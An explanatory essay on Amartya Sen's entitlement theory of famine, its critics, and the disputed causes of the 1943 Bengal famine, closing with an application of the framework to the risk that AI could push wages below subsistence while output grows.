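# Sen's entitlement theory of famine and the risk of destitution in an AI-rich economy

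## How can people starve when there is enough food?

The economist Amartya Sen developed the entitlement approach to explaining famine in the 1970s and set it out at length in *Poverty and Famines* (1981). He opens the book by distinguishing starvation, which means that some people do not have enough food to eat, from a shortage of food, which is only one possible cause of starvation. For Sen, whether a shortage caused a particular famine is a factual question that investigators have to settle case by case.

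Sen studied famine by asking who is able to command food, and by what means. He opposed the view, which he called food availability decline, that famine is caused by a fall in the amount of food per head. He thought this view had done practical harm, because officials who watched the total food supply could find it reassuring and do nothing while people starved.

That question applies beyond poor farming countries. An economy in which artificial intelligence did most of the work might produce far more than today's and still have people who own nothing and whose labour nobody wants to buy. Sen was not writing about that case, but he defined his concepts broadly, for economies in which people live by using or exchanging what they own.

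### Endowment and entitlement

A person's endowment is what they own at the start, including land, tools, animals, money and the ability to work. For many people, the ability to work is nearly all of it. Their entitlement is the set of all the bundles of goods they could legally obtain by using or exchanging that endowment. A peasant can grow rice and eat it, grow jute and sell it, or work for someone else and spend the wage. Each choice gives him a different bundle from the set. The set also includes what the state owes him by right, such as unemployment benefit, and accounts for the taxes he must pay.

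Sen lists four main sources of entitlement in a private market economy. People own what they get by trading with a willing party and what they produce with resources they own or have hired. They also own their labour power, and so whatever it earns or makes, and anything a previous owner has freely given or left to them. These entitlements form chains. In Sen's illustration, a man owns a loaf because he bought it with money from selling a bamboo umbrella, which he had made with bamboo from land he inherited from his father.

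Transfers, meaning income or goods received without work or sale, are part of a person's entitlement only if the person has a legal claim to them. This includes a pension guaranteed by law but excludes charity, since nobody has a legal claim to it before the giver decides to give. Sen uses "entitlement" to describe what a society's rules allow people to obtain, not to make a moral claim. He separates his project from the philosopher Robert Nozick's entitlement theory of justice, which concerns the property people ought to have.

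An appendix to the book states the condition for starvation in symbols. Let *x* be a person's endowment, written as a list of quantities with labour included. Let *E(x)* be the entitlement set, and let *F* be the set of all bundles that contain enough food to live on. Leaving aside charity and theft, the person must starve if

*E(x)* ∩ *F* = ∅,

that is, if the two sets have no bundle in common. This is entitlement failure. For someone who can only trade, at fixed prices, the condition reduces to arithmetic: value the endowment at market prices, find the cost of the cheapest adequate diet, and see whether the first sum falls short of the second. Labour counts at the going wage only if somebody hires it. Where there is no social security, Sen puts the entitlement from a jobless labourer's capacity to work at zero.

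People can starve because they lose part of their endowment, as when a family sells its land or its cattle die. They can also starve without losing anything they own, if their goods or work buy less food. For example, a barber may have the same scissors and skill as last year, but a haircut may now buy half as much rice. Sen remarks that such shifts in the terms of exchange are harder to trace than losses of property.

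Sen also distinguishes entitlement failures by how people get their food. A farmer who lives on his own crop and sees it fail suffers a direct entitlement failure. A labourer who cannot find work, or whose wage buys too little food, suffers a trade entitlement failure. This distinction is separate from whether a person's endowment has shrunk, as Osmani (1993), in *The Entitlement Approach to Famine*, shows with a fisherman who lives on rice. He may lose his boat, catch too little, or find that the price of fish has slumped. All three are trade entitlement failures because he relies on exchanging fish for rice, but only the loss of the boat reduces his endowment.

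Being poor is therefore not the same as being exposed to famine. A sharecropper, who farms another person's land for a share of the harvest, may live no better in a normal year than a hired hand. But he is paid in food, so a jump in the price of rice does not reduce the amount of food he earns. When a storm destroys part of every crop, all the sharecroppers have somewhat less work and earn somewhat less, while some of the hired hands lose their jobs.

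Sen says that people have "trade-independent security" if they could feed themselves from their own production, whatever happened in the markets. The economist Tjalling Koopmans pointed out in 1957 that standard models of a whole economy assume that everybody has this security. Sen replies that most people do not. Landless labourers and factory workers lack it, and so does a factory owner, unless he keeps a large stock of food.

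### Six people and 80 kilograms of rice

An invented example shows how a trade failure can happen without a shortage. Six people have 80 kg of rice a week, a third more than the 60 kg they need at 10 kg each. Two are sharecroppers, who each receive 12 kg as their share of the crop. The other 56 kg goes to market, where two rural labourers and two town workers each spend 20 rupees. With 80 rupees spent on 56 kg, the price settles at about 1.43 rupees per kg, and each buyer takes home 14 kg.

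Now the town workers' pay rises to 50 rupees, and they spend all of it on rice. Together, the buyers now spend 140 rupees on the same 56 kg, so the price rises to 2.50 rupees per kg.

| | Money spent | Rice before | Rice after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each sharecropper | none | 12 kg | 12 kg |
| Each labourer | 20 rupees, before and after | 14 kg | 8 kg |
| Each town worker | 20 rupees, then 50 | 14 kg | 20 kg |

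The labourers have the same strength, jobs and wages as before, but they are now 2 kg of rice short of an adequate diet. In terms of the formal condition, the cheapest adequate diet now costs 25 rupees and their labour earns 20. They can no longer afford that diet once town pay passes 36 rupees, when rice reaches 2 rupees a kilogram. A weekly tax of 5 rupees on each town worker, paid to the labourers, would bring the labourers back to 10 kg each and leave the town workers with 18 kg each.

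The example leaves out, among other things, any effort by the labourers to bargain for more or by farmers to grow more. These omissions matter less over a single season, when the harvest is already in. Sen built a fuller model on the same short-run assumption, with landowners, peasants, town workers, rural labourers and village craftsmen. Town workers get a guaranteed ration whatever the price of food, while the rural labourers' money wage is fixed. If the ration rises and the harvest does not, the landowners gain, the peasants stay where they were and the labourers lose. The craftsmen also lose, because the labourers who buy from them are poorer.

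Sen calls a famine a boom famine when some groups' rising incomes push food prices beyond what others can afford. In what he calls a slump famine, the victims' incomes collapse and prices may hardly move. Food can then leave a starving region, as it left Ireland in the 1840s, because the hungry have no money to buy it.

### A framework and a hypothesis

A worked example cannot show that any real famine happened this way, and whether particular famines did has long been disputed. *Poverty and Famines* proposes explaining a famine by asking which groups lost command over food and why. It also presents findings about particular famines, including Bengal in 1943, where Sen concluded that the food supply had not fallen seriously. The method could be sound even if those findings are wrong.

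Osmani argues that much of the criticism of Sen confuses the entitlement approach with a hypothesis about what causes famines. He found readers taking Sen to hold that modern famines do not come from falling food supply, or, more loosely, that in market economies they come from worsening terms of exchange and seldom from lost property. In his view Sen proposes neither hypothesis, and Sen himself called the approach "a general framework for analysing famines rather than one particular hypothesis". Under this approach, a failed harvest can be enough to cause a famine, but a famine can also occur without one.

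The confusion was understandable. In a 1977 article, Sen had used a narrower concept, the failure of "exchange entitlement", which excluded both lost property and failed subsistence crops. A famine among peasants whose harvest had died therefore did need a different explanation. Sen widened the concept in his 1981 book to cover such famines, but many readers still had the older one in mind. He also argued against the supply explanation in all his case studies, and with some heat.

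The result was a debate in which people answered claims that the other side had not made. Bowbrick, an economist who thought that a shortage had caused the Bengal famine, warned that Sen's theory would steer governments away from needed food imports. Osmani replied that a shortage, like other causes of famine, harms people by reducing their entitlements, and that imports may be the easiest remedy even where the total food supply was adequate. A remedy does not have to reverse the cause of the famine. In the six-person example, giving the two labourers 4 kg of imported rice would work as well as the tax.

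Kula, another critic, argued that China's famine of 1959–61 refuted Sen's theory because, by his account, townspeople had higher incomes than villagers but suffered more. Osmani answers that money gives no entitlement to food if it cannot buy any. He is right, but his answer also shows how easily the concept of entitlement can accommodate apparent counterexamples.

Sen later put more emphasis on food production. In a lecture in Florence, *Food entitlement and agricultural production*, he called it a mistake to treat entitlement as independent of food production, and explained that he had stressed the other influences in 1981 because everyone already understood the link with harvests. More accurate harvest figures for Bengal could overturn his account of that famine without overturning the entitlement framework, and the framework gains no support if his figures hold up.

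### What the approach leaves out

Sen admitted four limits in the book, and later critics pursued most of them. One is that property rights can be vague, especially in societies where custom governs land and its produce. Sen responded by looking for large shifts in what people could claim, which can be decisive even when the exact limits of those claims are unclear. Osmani reads "legal" broadly enough to include established custom.

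Another limit is that people sometimes eat less than they could, out of ignorance, apathy or fixed food habits. Sen doubted that this mattered much in famines, and found little evidence that starving Bengalis had refused wheat because they were used to rice. Alex de Waal, who studied famines in Sudan, raised the harder case of people who went hungry rather than sell their animals for grain, so that they would still have a livelihood when the famine ended. He argued that they chose to starve, which a theory about people who have no choice could not explain.

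Osmani replies by assessing entitlement over a longer period. If a family can eat properly this year or next year but not both, then no plan open to it provides enough food for both years, and its entitlement has failed over the two years together. This seems right for such a family, but an observer needs to know what the family expects next year before calling its hunger an entitlement failure.

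Sen also conceded that many famine deaths, in some cases most of them, come from epidemics that follow their own patterns. De Waal found that death rates across regions and social groups bore little relation to how badly each had lost command over food. Crowding, migration and dirty water explained more. Osmani accepts this but replies that Sen set out to explain how famines begin, not how they unfold. The theory is therefore much less useful for predicting who will die.

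The theory's remaining limit is that it leaves out illegal seizure, such as looting, because entitlement covers only what people can get within the law. Sen thought this tolerable because most recent famines had taken place in orderly societies, where police protected the food shops and people starved without anyone breaking the law. "The law stands between food availability and food entitlement," he wrote. De Waal's African cases were less orderly. When fighters of Renamo, a rebel movement in Mozambique, took peasants' food, the peasants kept their legal right to it, so on a strict reading their entitlement had not shrunk.

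### Is it a truism?

Osmani answered the Renamo case by defining entitlement as what a person can in practice obtain by legal means, which the raids had plainly reduced. De Waal replied that this made the statement "every famine is an entitlement failure" true by definition. Gasper (1993), in *Entitlements Analysis*, reviews the exchange and concludes that Sen's scheme is a way of organising an inquiry and falls well short of a full causal theory. Osmani similarly says that mass entitlement failure defines a famine but does not explain it.

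This resolves the logical problem, but leaves an approach that hardly any famine could refute. Sen had named two kinds of famine that would count against it, those that arose from looting and those among people who could have eaten but did not. Osmani's practical definition covers the looting, and his longer time horizon covers much of the voluntary hunger. The value of the approach must therefore lie in the questions it leads people to ask, and these are useful. Total food supply alone cannot explain why hired labourers starved while sharecroppers in the next field did not, but investigators can look for an explanation by comparing each group's endowments and terms of exchange.

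Another complaint is that economists already knew all this. T. N. Srinivasan, otherwise sympathetic, called the approach "a fancy name for elementary ideas", and Ashok Mitra wrote that Sen had told readers nothing their great-grandmothers did not know. Amrita Rangasami made the historical case in detail. British officials in nineteenth-century India wrote Famine Codes that told local administrators to watch prices, wages and employment as well as crops. In 1862 one of these officials, Baird Smith, had already described India's famines as famines of work more than of food.

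Osmani accepts most of this evidence but argues that Sen and the officials started from different points. The officials began with a failed harvest and traced its effects through lost jobs and higher grain prices, whereas Sen began with the people who could not get food and worked back to the cause, which might have nothing to do with the harvest. Thomas Malthus arguably began with the harvest too. His 1800 pamphlet, which Sen restates as a model in an appendix, describes poor relief bidding up the price of corn in a year of bad crops. Gasper is blunter and thinks most of Sen's arguments were not new. He attributes their influence to how Sen assembled them and to their timing, in a world of large food stocks and televised famines.

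The objection about households is stronger. Each labourer in the rice example ends with 8 kg, but the theory so far doesn't explain how he, his wife and his daughters divide it. Osmani takes the individual as the basic unit but allows an analyst to treat a household as one person, and *Poverty and Famines* does much the same when it compares occupations. Gasper describes research by Naila Kabeer and others on what happens within households. In Bangladesh, what a woman receives through her family depends partly on whether her relatives recognise her work as a contribution and on how far they can intimidate her. Her earnings from her own labour depend less on either.

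In the Florence lecture, Sen addresses this objection by extending entitlement beyond legal ownership to include norms of sharing, such as the belief in some societies that girls have a weaker claim to good food than boys. This meets the objection but makes the theory somewhat less precise, because family members dispute and break such norms in ways that are harder to observe than a wage or a price.

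Stephen Devereux, in a later review of the limits Sen had admitted, thought the approach had more basic problems than its treatment of households. He objected to its methodological individualism, which explains social events through the situations of individuals, and to the priority it gives to economic causes over social and political ones. He wanted a complementary analysis of how families, communities and other institutions outside the market help to decide who gets food, and how armed groups and governments break the rules of ownership. A defender can reply that all of these may enter the link between endowment and entitlement. But Gasper notes that this link already combines many influences, and that Sen and Jean Drèze examined those influences separately when they turned to policy in 1989.

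## What caused the Bengal famine of 1943?

Sen studied the Bengal famine more closely than any other, and it is the one his critics have disputed most. In 1943 Bengal was a province of British India, with about 60 million people who got most of their calories from rice. Sen's explanation of the famine depends on his finding that the food supply had not fallen seriously.

### The course of the famine

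Japanese forces took Rangoon in March 1942, and rice from Burma stopped reaching Bengal. *‘Sufficiency and Sufficiency and Sufficiency’* (Ó Gráda, 2010) describes these imports as a small part of what the province ate. But Madras and Ceylon had relied on Burma too, and buyers there now wanted Indian rice.

In May, officials who feared an invasion began clearing much of the river country of boats that could carry more than ten people. They also took about 40,000 tons of rice out of three coastal districts. Most of that rice later went on sale elsewhere in Bengal, but the loss of the boats ruined many fishermen and boatmen.

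During 1942 the provinces also stopped exporting grain to one another. At the year-end harvest, a maund (about 37 kg) of winter rice sold for 14 rupees in Bengal, 8 in Bihar and about 6 in Orissa, but merchants could not legally carry rice across the border to close the gap. Meanwhile the government was paying for unprecedented military construction in Bengal, partly by printing money. Calcutta made much of India's war equipment, and from August 1942 employers and officials guaranteed food to more than a million workers there.

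On 16 October 1942 a cyclone and three tidal waves hit the western coast, killing 14,500 people and 190,000 cattle by Bowbrick's account. Torrential rain followed, and then a fungal disease of the rice. The winter crop normally supplied nearly three-quarters of the year's rice. Officials estimated that winter's crop at 83 per cent of the average for the previous four years.

The wholesale price of rice in Calcutta was 13 to 14 rupees a maund in December 1942. It rose to 21 rupees in March 1943, passed 30 in May and reached 37 in August. Black-market prices in parts of eastern Bengal later rose to about 80. District officers reported people going without food in February and deaths in the streets in June. By October, Calcutta had at least 100,000 starving and sick people, most of them from the countryside.

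Relief came late. The Bengal government did not make relief for the destitute in Calcutta official policy until August. It never declared a famine, which would have obliged it to provide the work and rations the Famine Code required. The governor explained that he did not have the food to do so. On 31 July the war cabinet in London offered only 50,000 tons of Australian wheat and 100,000 tons of Iraqi barley, and in September it again refused to divert ships. Lord Wavell, who became Viceroy in October, sent in the army to distribute grain. A very large harvest in December ended the worst of the hunger, but cholera, malaria and smallpox kept killing people through much of 1944.

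There is no reliable count of the dead. In 1945 the Famine Inquiry Commission, appointed by the government of India, put the toll at about 1.5 million. W. R. Aykroyd, one of its members, later thought this too low, but not by as much as critics who put the toll at three to four million. Sen reworked the Commission's method and arrived at about three million. Bowbrick reports in *Academics contest Amartya Sen's "facts" on famine* that the demographers Tim Dyson and Arup Maharatna concluded in 1991 that Sen had overstated the deaths by about 50 per cent, which would put the toll near two million.

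### Sen's evidence

Sen began with the Commission's figures. For each year, he added up the previous December's winter crop, that year's spring and autumn crops, and net imports. The total for 1943 was about 5 per cent below the average of the previous five years but 13 per cent above 1941, when there was no famine.

He then made several corrections, choosing assumptions that counted against his conclusion. He included wheat, assumed that the population was growing by 1 per cent a year when the census suggested about half that, and removed the extra grain that arrived too late in 1943 to prevent starvation. Supply per head was still nearly 7 per cent higher than in 1941.

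Comparing 1943 with 1941 helps Sen's case, however, because the winter crop of December 1940 had been very poor. Bowbrick notes that 1941 saw shortages and isolated outbreaks of famine. The five-year average is a fairer standard, and with Sen's assumed population growth, supply per head in 1943 was roughly 8 per cent below it. If the crop figures are right, this is still a modest fall for a famine that killed millions.

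Sen next asked how much rice people could get for what they sold. He used records from around Bolpur, a market town in western Bengal, and indexed the amount of rice each item would buy, setting December 1941 at 100.

| Item sold | September 1942 | November 1942 | May 1943 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A day's unskilled farm labour by a man | 88 | 38 | 24 |
| Fish | 132 | 68 | 27 |
| Milk | 88 | 45 | 21 |
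| A haircut | 88 | 45 | 18 |

By May 1943 a labourer's money wage had risen by about a third, while the price of rice had risen to more than five times its starting level. The barber still charged the 1941 price for a haircut, which now bought less than a fifth as much rice. These figures come from one locality, and the wage figures from the log books of a single farm and dairy, but the Commission's rougher index for the whole province shows a similar collapse in what farm wages could buy.

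If the famine was caused by people no longer earning enough to buy rice, those who sold labour, services or fish should have suffered more than those who grew rice. Sen tested this with a survey by the statistician P. C. Mahalanobis and colleagues, who had sampled a fifth of the families in each of 386 villages. Between January 1943 and May 1944, 9.6 per cent of fishing families in the sample became destitute, as did 6.0 per cent of transport workers and 4.6 per cent of agricultural labourers, compared with 1.3 per cent of peasants and sharecroppers.

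These percentages look small for such a disaster, partly because a survey of survivors cannot include families that died out. A study of five villages in Faridpur, a badly affected eastern district, tried to count those families. It found that 40 per cent of agricultural labouring families had been "wiped off" during 1943, compared with 6 per cent of peasants and sharecroppers.

Bowbrick objects that Sen used raw numbers from the larger survey when weighted results were available. Since the surveyors picked areas partly by how severe the famine was, the exact percentages may not hold for Bengal as a whole. The ranking of groups is more reliable, because the Faridpur study also found labourers far worse off than peasants.

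### Why Sen called it a boom famine

Sen traced the rise in prices to the war. The government was spending heavily in Bengal, and Britain had promised to repay more than half of India's war expenditure later. These promises, known as sterling balances, counted as reserves, against which the Reserve Bank of India could issue notes worth about two and a half times their value. Spending that Britain would eventually repay therefore added more to inflation than spending India paid for itself.

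The new money went to soldiers, builders, factory workers and traders, and the subsidised schemes also protected many people in Calcutta. Most farm labourers gained nothing. Rice prices had been fairly stable for decades, and customary wages were slow to adjust. As in the earlier six-person example, buyers with more money raised the price for those whose incomes had stayed the same.

In Sen's account, a second phase began around March 1943. The winter crop was mediocre, and farmers and traders who expected prices to keep rising held rice back, which turned a moderate shortfall in the harvest into a much larger one in the market. Villagers who were spending everything on rice stopped buying fish, milk and craft goods, and the people who sold these things became destitute in turn.

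The timing only partly supports this account. Rice in Calcutta cost about 42 per cent more in mid-September 1942 than it had the previous December, although the storm was still a month away and supply that year was exceptionally high. War demand or the loss of Burma could explain that rise, but a failed harvest could not. Yet in September a day's farm labour near Bolpur still bought nearly nine-tenths as much rice as before. The amount it bought collapsed in October and November, as the cyclone and the disease struck, and most of the rise in price came after that.

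Bowbrick also checks whether people in Greater Calcutta could have eaten the missing rice. He calculates that the city's roughly six million people would have had to eat twice their normal amount to leave the rest of Bengal so hungry. The trade figures suggest that they ate 12 to 45 per cent less than usual, depending on the population assumed for the city.

Sen had elsewhere given a simpler illustration, in which half of the poorest fifth of the population doubled its income and ate more. Bowbrick calculates that this would raise total consumption by only 1.8 per cent. He understates the importance of this increase, which equals a year's rice for about a million people. But higher prices make most buyers cut back somewhat, so the loss would not fall entirely on the poorest. It is hard to see how a shift of this size could cause a famine that may have affected two-thirds of the population.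 Extra eating by people with war incomes therefore cannot be the whole explanation. Either much of the rice stayed in storage, or there was less of it than Sen believed.

### How reliable were the crop figures?

Bowbrick argues that nobody knew how much rice Bengal had. The official figure for the winter crop was a forecast. A local officer responsible for about 400 square miles judged how far the planted area differed from normal, and his superiors adjusted the result as they saw fit. It is unclear whether they allowed fully for fields that had been planted and then lost to flood or disease. When Mahalanobis later ran sample surveys of crops, his results ranged from 47 to 153 per cent of the official estimates. Bowbrick concludes that the 1942 winter crop could have been 11 per cent larger than that of 1940 or 20 per cent smaller.

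Sen's other main objection was to the Commission's view that unusually little old rice had been carried over into 1943. He answered that nobody had recorded the size of this stock, and used two- and three-year averages of supply to argue that it was unlikely to have fallen sharply.

Bowbrick replies that a missing record is no reason to ignore stocks. In an illustrative calculation from the Commission's figures, he starts with two million tons in store, assumes average consumption, and finds Bengal nearly a third of a million tons short by November 1943. He admits that he chose the opening stock arbitrarily, and adding a third of a million tons to it would remove the deficit. The calculation shows that Sen's supply figures are compatible with a serious shortage late in 1943, but not that one occurred.

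The historian Mark Tauger drew attention to different evidence, from harvested rice. S. Y. Padmanabhan, a plant pathologist, had reported in 1973 that the fungus destroyed 90 per cent of some varieties, and he knew of no epidemic as devastating in the plant pathology literature. Bowbrick, in a note on the blog Socioproctology (2012), credits Tauger with recognising the importance of this work.

Yields from research stations are better evidence of what the disease could do than a forecast made before anyone had seen the damage. But they cover only particular varieties on particular plots, so nobody can turn them into a total for Bengal without knowing which varieties farmers grew and how far the disease spread. Still, they suggest that the official figure for the winter crop was too high.

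Sen (2011) responded to Tauger in the *New York Review of Books* by distinguishing a fall in food availability from a shortfall of supply relative to demand. He had made the same reply to Bowbrick in 1986. Sen says that war spending had created intense excess demand for food, so a shortage in the market did not prove that supply had fallen over time (quoted at length in Elahi 2023, *FAD*).

The distinction is sound, and it means that high prices alone do not prove the harvest failed. It does not refute the complaint that the harvest figures were wrong. Elahi thinks the dispute is largely about terminology. Bowbrick (2026) rejects this in *Ethical and Economic Problems with Elahi’s Paper ‘FAD’*, and he is right that the size of the 1942 crop is a question of fact.

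### The search for hoarded rice

Officials at the time also believed that Bengal had enough rice and that people were hiding it. In June 1943 they sent 30,000 temporary workers to help count stocks in the districts, and in August 2,850 officers searched homes and businesses in Calcutta and neighbouring Howrah. The district search found a little over 300,000 tons, less than a fortnight's supply for the province, and the Bengal government said hardly any of it was surplus. The search in the two cities found almost no illegal hoards.

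Ó Gráda uses these results to argue that speculation did not cause the famine. He adds that only 43 of the 622 people the authorities prosecuted for hoarding or profiteering in July 1943 had dealt in rice. Prices also suggest that speculation was not the cause. If traders had been holding large stocks, the good harvest of December 1943 should have made them sell, and rice should have become very cheap. But in early 1944 its inflation-adjusted price was about the same as two years before.

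None of these tests is decisive. Searchers could miss small amounts of extra rice spread over millions of farms, prosecutions depend partly on whom the police pursue, and Ó Gráda accepts that government buying may have held up prices in 1944. But officials looked hard for big speculative hoards and did not find them, which weakens the part of Sen's account that Bowbrick's arithmetic had made most important.

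Ó Gráda concludes that there was a real shortfall of rice, though he thinks its size is impossible to establish. Even a normal crop of nine million tons gave people about a pound of rice a day, fewer than 2,000 calories for a grown man, so Bengal had little margin. He thinks the province might have coped in peacetime. But in 1943 neighbouring provinces would not sell it food, and the war cabinet knew of the shortfall but chose to use its ships for the war rather than to bring in food.

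Sen had condemned the refusal of shipping too, arguing that relief needs a large supply of food whatever caused the famine. According to the Oxford politics blog, Madhusree Mukerjee, whose book on Churchill and Bengal concentrates on those shipping decisions, told a seminar that Sen's entitlement argument remained a true and profound explanation. Sen and Ó Gráda therefore disagree less than one might expect from the long quarrel. Both hold that wartime policy turned a bad situation into a catastrophe, but they disagree about how large Bengal's rice shortage was before the policy took effect.

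Sen and Bowbrick also differ over what misled the officials. Sen blames their reliance on total supply, which they calculated to be only slightly short. Bowbrick thinks the fatal error was the calculation itself, and he complains that officials who blamed inflation and hoarding had reached the same diagnosis as Sen. Both criticisms can be correct. Better crop estimates might have prompted earlier requests for imports, and anyone who compared farm wages with the price of rice in November 1942 could have seen the danger without crop estimates.

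### What a shortage would leave unexplained

If the 1942 winter crop was much smaller than the official estimate, as Tauger and Bowbrick believe, then food availability fell sharply and Sen's hypothesis about Bengal is wrong. But a smaller food supply would not explain why fishing families became destitute at seven times the rate of peasants and sharecroppers.

However, the same evidence cannot support Sen's hypothesis over a crop failure. Bowbrick points out that every severe shortage ruins some occupations before others, and the Commission described this in detail while blaming the harvest. Labourers would have starved before sharecroppers whether a war boom or a crop fungus had raised the price of rice.

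Where people died is evidence against a simple link between local crop loss and death. The storm and the disease did most of their damage in the west, where official forecasts put the winter crop in several divisions at less than half that of 1941. Yet nearly two-thirds of the excess deaths between mid-1943 and mid-1944 were in the east. In Ó Gráda's statistical comparison of 24 divisions, the fall in farm output explained little of the variation in deaths, while mortality was higher where population was dense and literacy among the young was low. This result is only suggestive, because the divisions were few and the data poor. Crop failures in the west could still cause starvation in the east, which normally depended on rice from elsewhere.

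Bengal probably lost more food than Sen allowed, at a time when war spending had already weakened the position of people who lived by wages and services. The wartime boom alone seems too small to have caused so large a famine.

### Sen's other cases

Sen's three other case studies, all from the 1970s, vary in how well they support his theory. In Ethiopia in 1973, he estimated that national food output had fallen by at most 7 per cent, although the harvest failed badly in Wollo, the worst-hit province. The dispute is over whether poor roads kept food out of Wollo or people there had no money to buy it. Sen pointed out that food prices in the province's main market stayed close to normal and that some grain left the province. In the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, he accepted that food availability had declined. By 1973 calories per head were 14 per cent below their early-1960s level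 in Mali and 11 per cent below it in Niger. The question is whether his approach adds anything to an explanation by drought. He answered that national averages could not explain why nomadic herders, about a tenth of the population, suffered so much more than others. Bangladesh in 1974 is the clearest challenge to the food availability decline explanation, since grain available per head, at 15.9 ounces a day, was the highest between 1971 and 1975. Elahi objects that the floods still wiped out the food stocks of labourers and small farmers, so availability did decline in their villages. The annual figure also leaves out the flood damage to the next winter's crop and obscures a fall in imports that autumn. In September and October Bangladesh imported less than a fifth as much grain as a year earlier. It had cancelled purchases for lack of dollars, and the United States was threatening to cut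 off food aid over Bangladesh's jute exports to Cuba.

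## Could AI push wages below the cost of living while output grows?

By May 1943, farm labourers in Bengal earned higher money wages than before the crisis but could no longer buy enough rice. People in an AI-rich economy could end up in the same position if their wages fell, if necessities became dearer, or both. A person is destitute if

*wages + income from property + transfers < price of a minimum basket*,

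where the basket contains the food, housing, energy and other things a person cannot do without. This is Sen's arithmetic for somebody who can only trade, with two changes. The basket contains more than food, so a destitute person may still be able to eat by going without heating or a home. Charity also counts as income here.

For someone with no property and no transfers, the test depends only on the wage and the price of the basket, not on output per head.

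### How AI could lower wages

Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, argues that wages could eventually fall below what a person needs to stay alive. By AGI, or artificial general intelligence, he means AI that can replace people in every kind of work, including physical work and any new jobs that appear later. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

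*Y = A L^a K^b*

Here *Y* is output, *L* is labour, *K* is capital such as factories and roads, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponents *a* and *b* are positive and add up to 1 or less. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour, which is *aAL^(a−1)K^b*. Adding labour lowers the wage because *a* is less than 1, while adding capital or improving technology raises it.

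An AI that can do everything a worker does counts as extra labour in this formula. Firms could run more AIs as fast as they could build the hardware, but doubling capital such as the American railway network would take far longer. If labour grows much faster than capital, wages fall.

Barnett concedes that this is too simple, because AIs would also build factories and improve technology. If labour and capital grow together, the effect on the wage depends on the sum of the exponents, *a + b*. When the sum is 1, doubling both inputs doubles output and leaves the wage unchanged. The sum is less than 1 if output also depends on a fixed resource such as land, which investment cannot readily increase. Each worker, human or artificial, then has less land to work with, and the wage falls even though capital has grown as fast as labour.

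To illustrate the size of these effects, suppose that *a* is 0.6, *b* is 0.3, land accounts for the remaining 0.1, and AI multiplies the supply of labour by 100.

| What else changes | Output, as a multiple of before | Wage, as a share of before |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16 | 16% |
| Capital also grows 100-fold | 63 | 63% |
| Capital grows 100-fold and technology improves by 58% | 100 | 100% |

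In all three rows, people now supply a hundredth of the labour, so the labour share (the part of national income that people receive for their work) falls from 60 per cent to 0.6 per cent. In the last row, the wage does not fall. A collapsing labour share can therefore accompany either stable wages or very low ones.

In an economy with only human workers, wages cannot stay below subsistence for long, because workers die, labour becomes scarcer and wages recover. Barnett points out that AGI would remove this floor. The lowest sustainable wage would become the running cost of an AI that could do the same job, and he expects that to fall below the cost of feeding a person. He also imagines AIs becoming so numerous that their owners bid up the price of land, which makes food expensive.

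Technology could keep wages rising for many years, as it has since the Industrial Revolution, but Barnett doubts it could do so for ever. Productivity growth of 1 per cent a year for 30,000 years would multiply productivity by about 10^129, a factor larger than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once innovation slows, fixed resources start to push wages down again.

Barnett puts the chance of wages falling below subsistence at about 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100 years. He presents these odds as guesses, and they allow for laws that protect human workers and for customers who prefer human workers. The physical limits on technology do little to support either figure, since innovation could outpace the scarcity of land for centuries before reaching those limits. A wage crash by 2045 would require AI labour to outpace capital and technology much sooner.

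Barnett's forecast is only about wages. He writes that he is "not arguing that humans will starve to death after AGI," since people could live on dividends, welfare payments or charity. He does not mention Sen, but Sen's framework makes the same distinction between what a person's labour earns and everything the person can obtain.

### Why comparative advantage does not guarantee a living

A common reply to such forecasts is that people will always have work because of comparative advantage. Even if AIs are better at everything, people gain by specialising in the work where AIs' relative advantage over them is smallest and trading for the rest.

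Suppose that renting an AI costs $2 a day, and that in a day it can write 100 reports or make 20 repairs. A person can write one report or make two repairs. Each repair the AI makes takes the time it needs to write five reports, while the person gives up only half a report, so the person should specialise in repairs. But since anyone can rent an AI for $2, a report sells for 2 cents and a repair for 10 cents. The person earns 20 cents a day from repairs, which is ten times what they would earn from reports but still not enough to buy a meal.

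Barnett is right that the principle guarantees gains from trade but doesn't guarantee that they are enough to live on. The person's earnings in this example depend on the $2 rent. If renting an AI cost $200 a day, the person would earn $20 for the same two repairs.

### Why average wages might hold up

The economist Pascual Restrepo gives a reason to expect the price of AI work to stay high. His model in *We Won't be Missed* (2025) assumes that a finite amount of computing power can do any kind of work and that total computing power keeps growing. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which the economy needs in order to keep growing, from supplementary work, which it can grow without. Producing energy is probably a bottleneck, while hospitality and the arts may be supplementary.

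Firms eventually automate all the bottleneck work. They may leave some supplementary work to people, but only where wages are too low to make automation worthwhile. If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run is

*Y = v(Q + C)*,

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *C* is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and *v* is the output from one unit of computing power. Each worker earns *v* times the computing power needed to replace them. As *Q* grows and *C* does not, the labour share tends to zero.

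Wages do not fall towards zero, because *v* settles at a positive level. Each new unit of computing power adds as much output as the last, so AI work still earns more than the cost of its electricity, however plentiful it becomes. In Barnett's long run, by contrast, each extra AI adds less output than the one before, until it barely covers its running cost.

Restrepo also argues that total wages cannot fall below their level before AGI. If a small, representative group of workers moved to a zone without AGI and worked as they used to, they would produce as much as before. If they earned less than that in the AGI economy, the move would raise total output, and a competitive economy would already have made such a profitable change.

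Restrepo acknowledges that this argument fails if production needs finite resources other than computing power and human skill. For example, a group that wanted to farm in the old way would have to outbid data centres for its land. He expects the damage to be limited because AGI would also help expand the supply of land and energy. He also says that the combined income from wages, land and other scarce inputs would still rise, and that "we own these other factors just as we own labor".

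That is true of a population as a whole but not of every person in it. If wages fall and land rents rise by more, a tenant who owns no land is poorer.

The two models are more alike than their conclusions. Barnett's formula also gives stable or rising wages if there is no fixed resource and capital keeps pace with AI labour. The models differ over how tightly land, energy and materials will constrain an economy full of AIs, and how far AIs can loosen those constraints. These are empirical questions, but nobody has measured the answers, which may differ between the next few decades and the very long run.

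Even if Restrepo is right about total wages, some workers' wages could fall sharply. He describes a gradual transition if computing power is scarce, because firms can automate each task only when enough of it is available. If computing power is plentiful and progress depends on better algorithms, the changes come in jumps. Workers whose tasks AI cannot yet do earn large premiums, then lose them when AI takes over the last of those tasks. Some workers can therefore be destitute even when the average wage is high, just as people starved in Bengal despite the amount of food available per head.

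### Will people still pay for human work?

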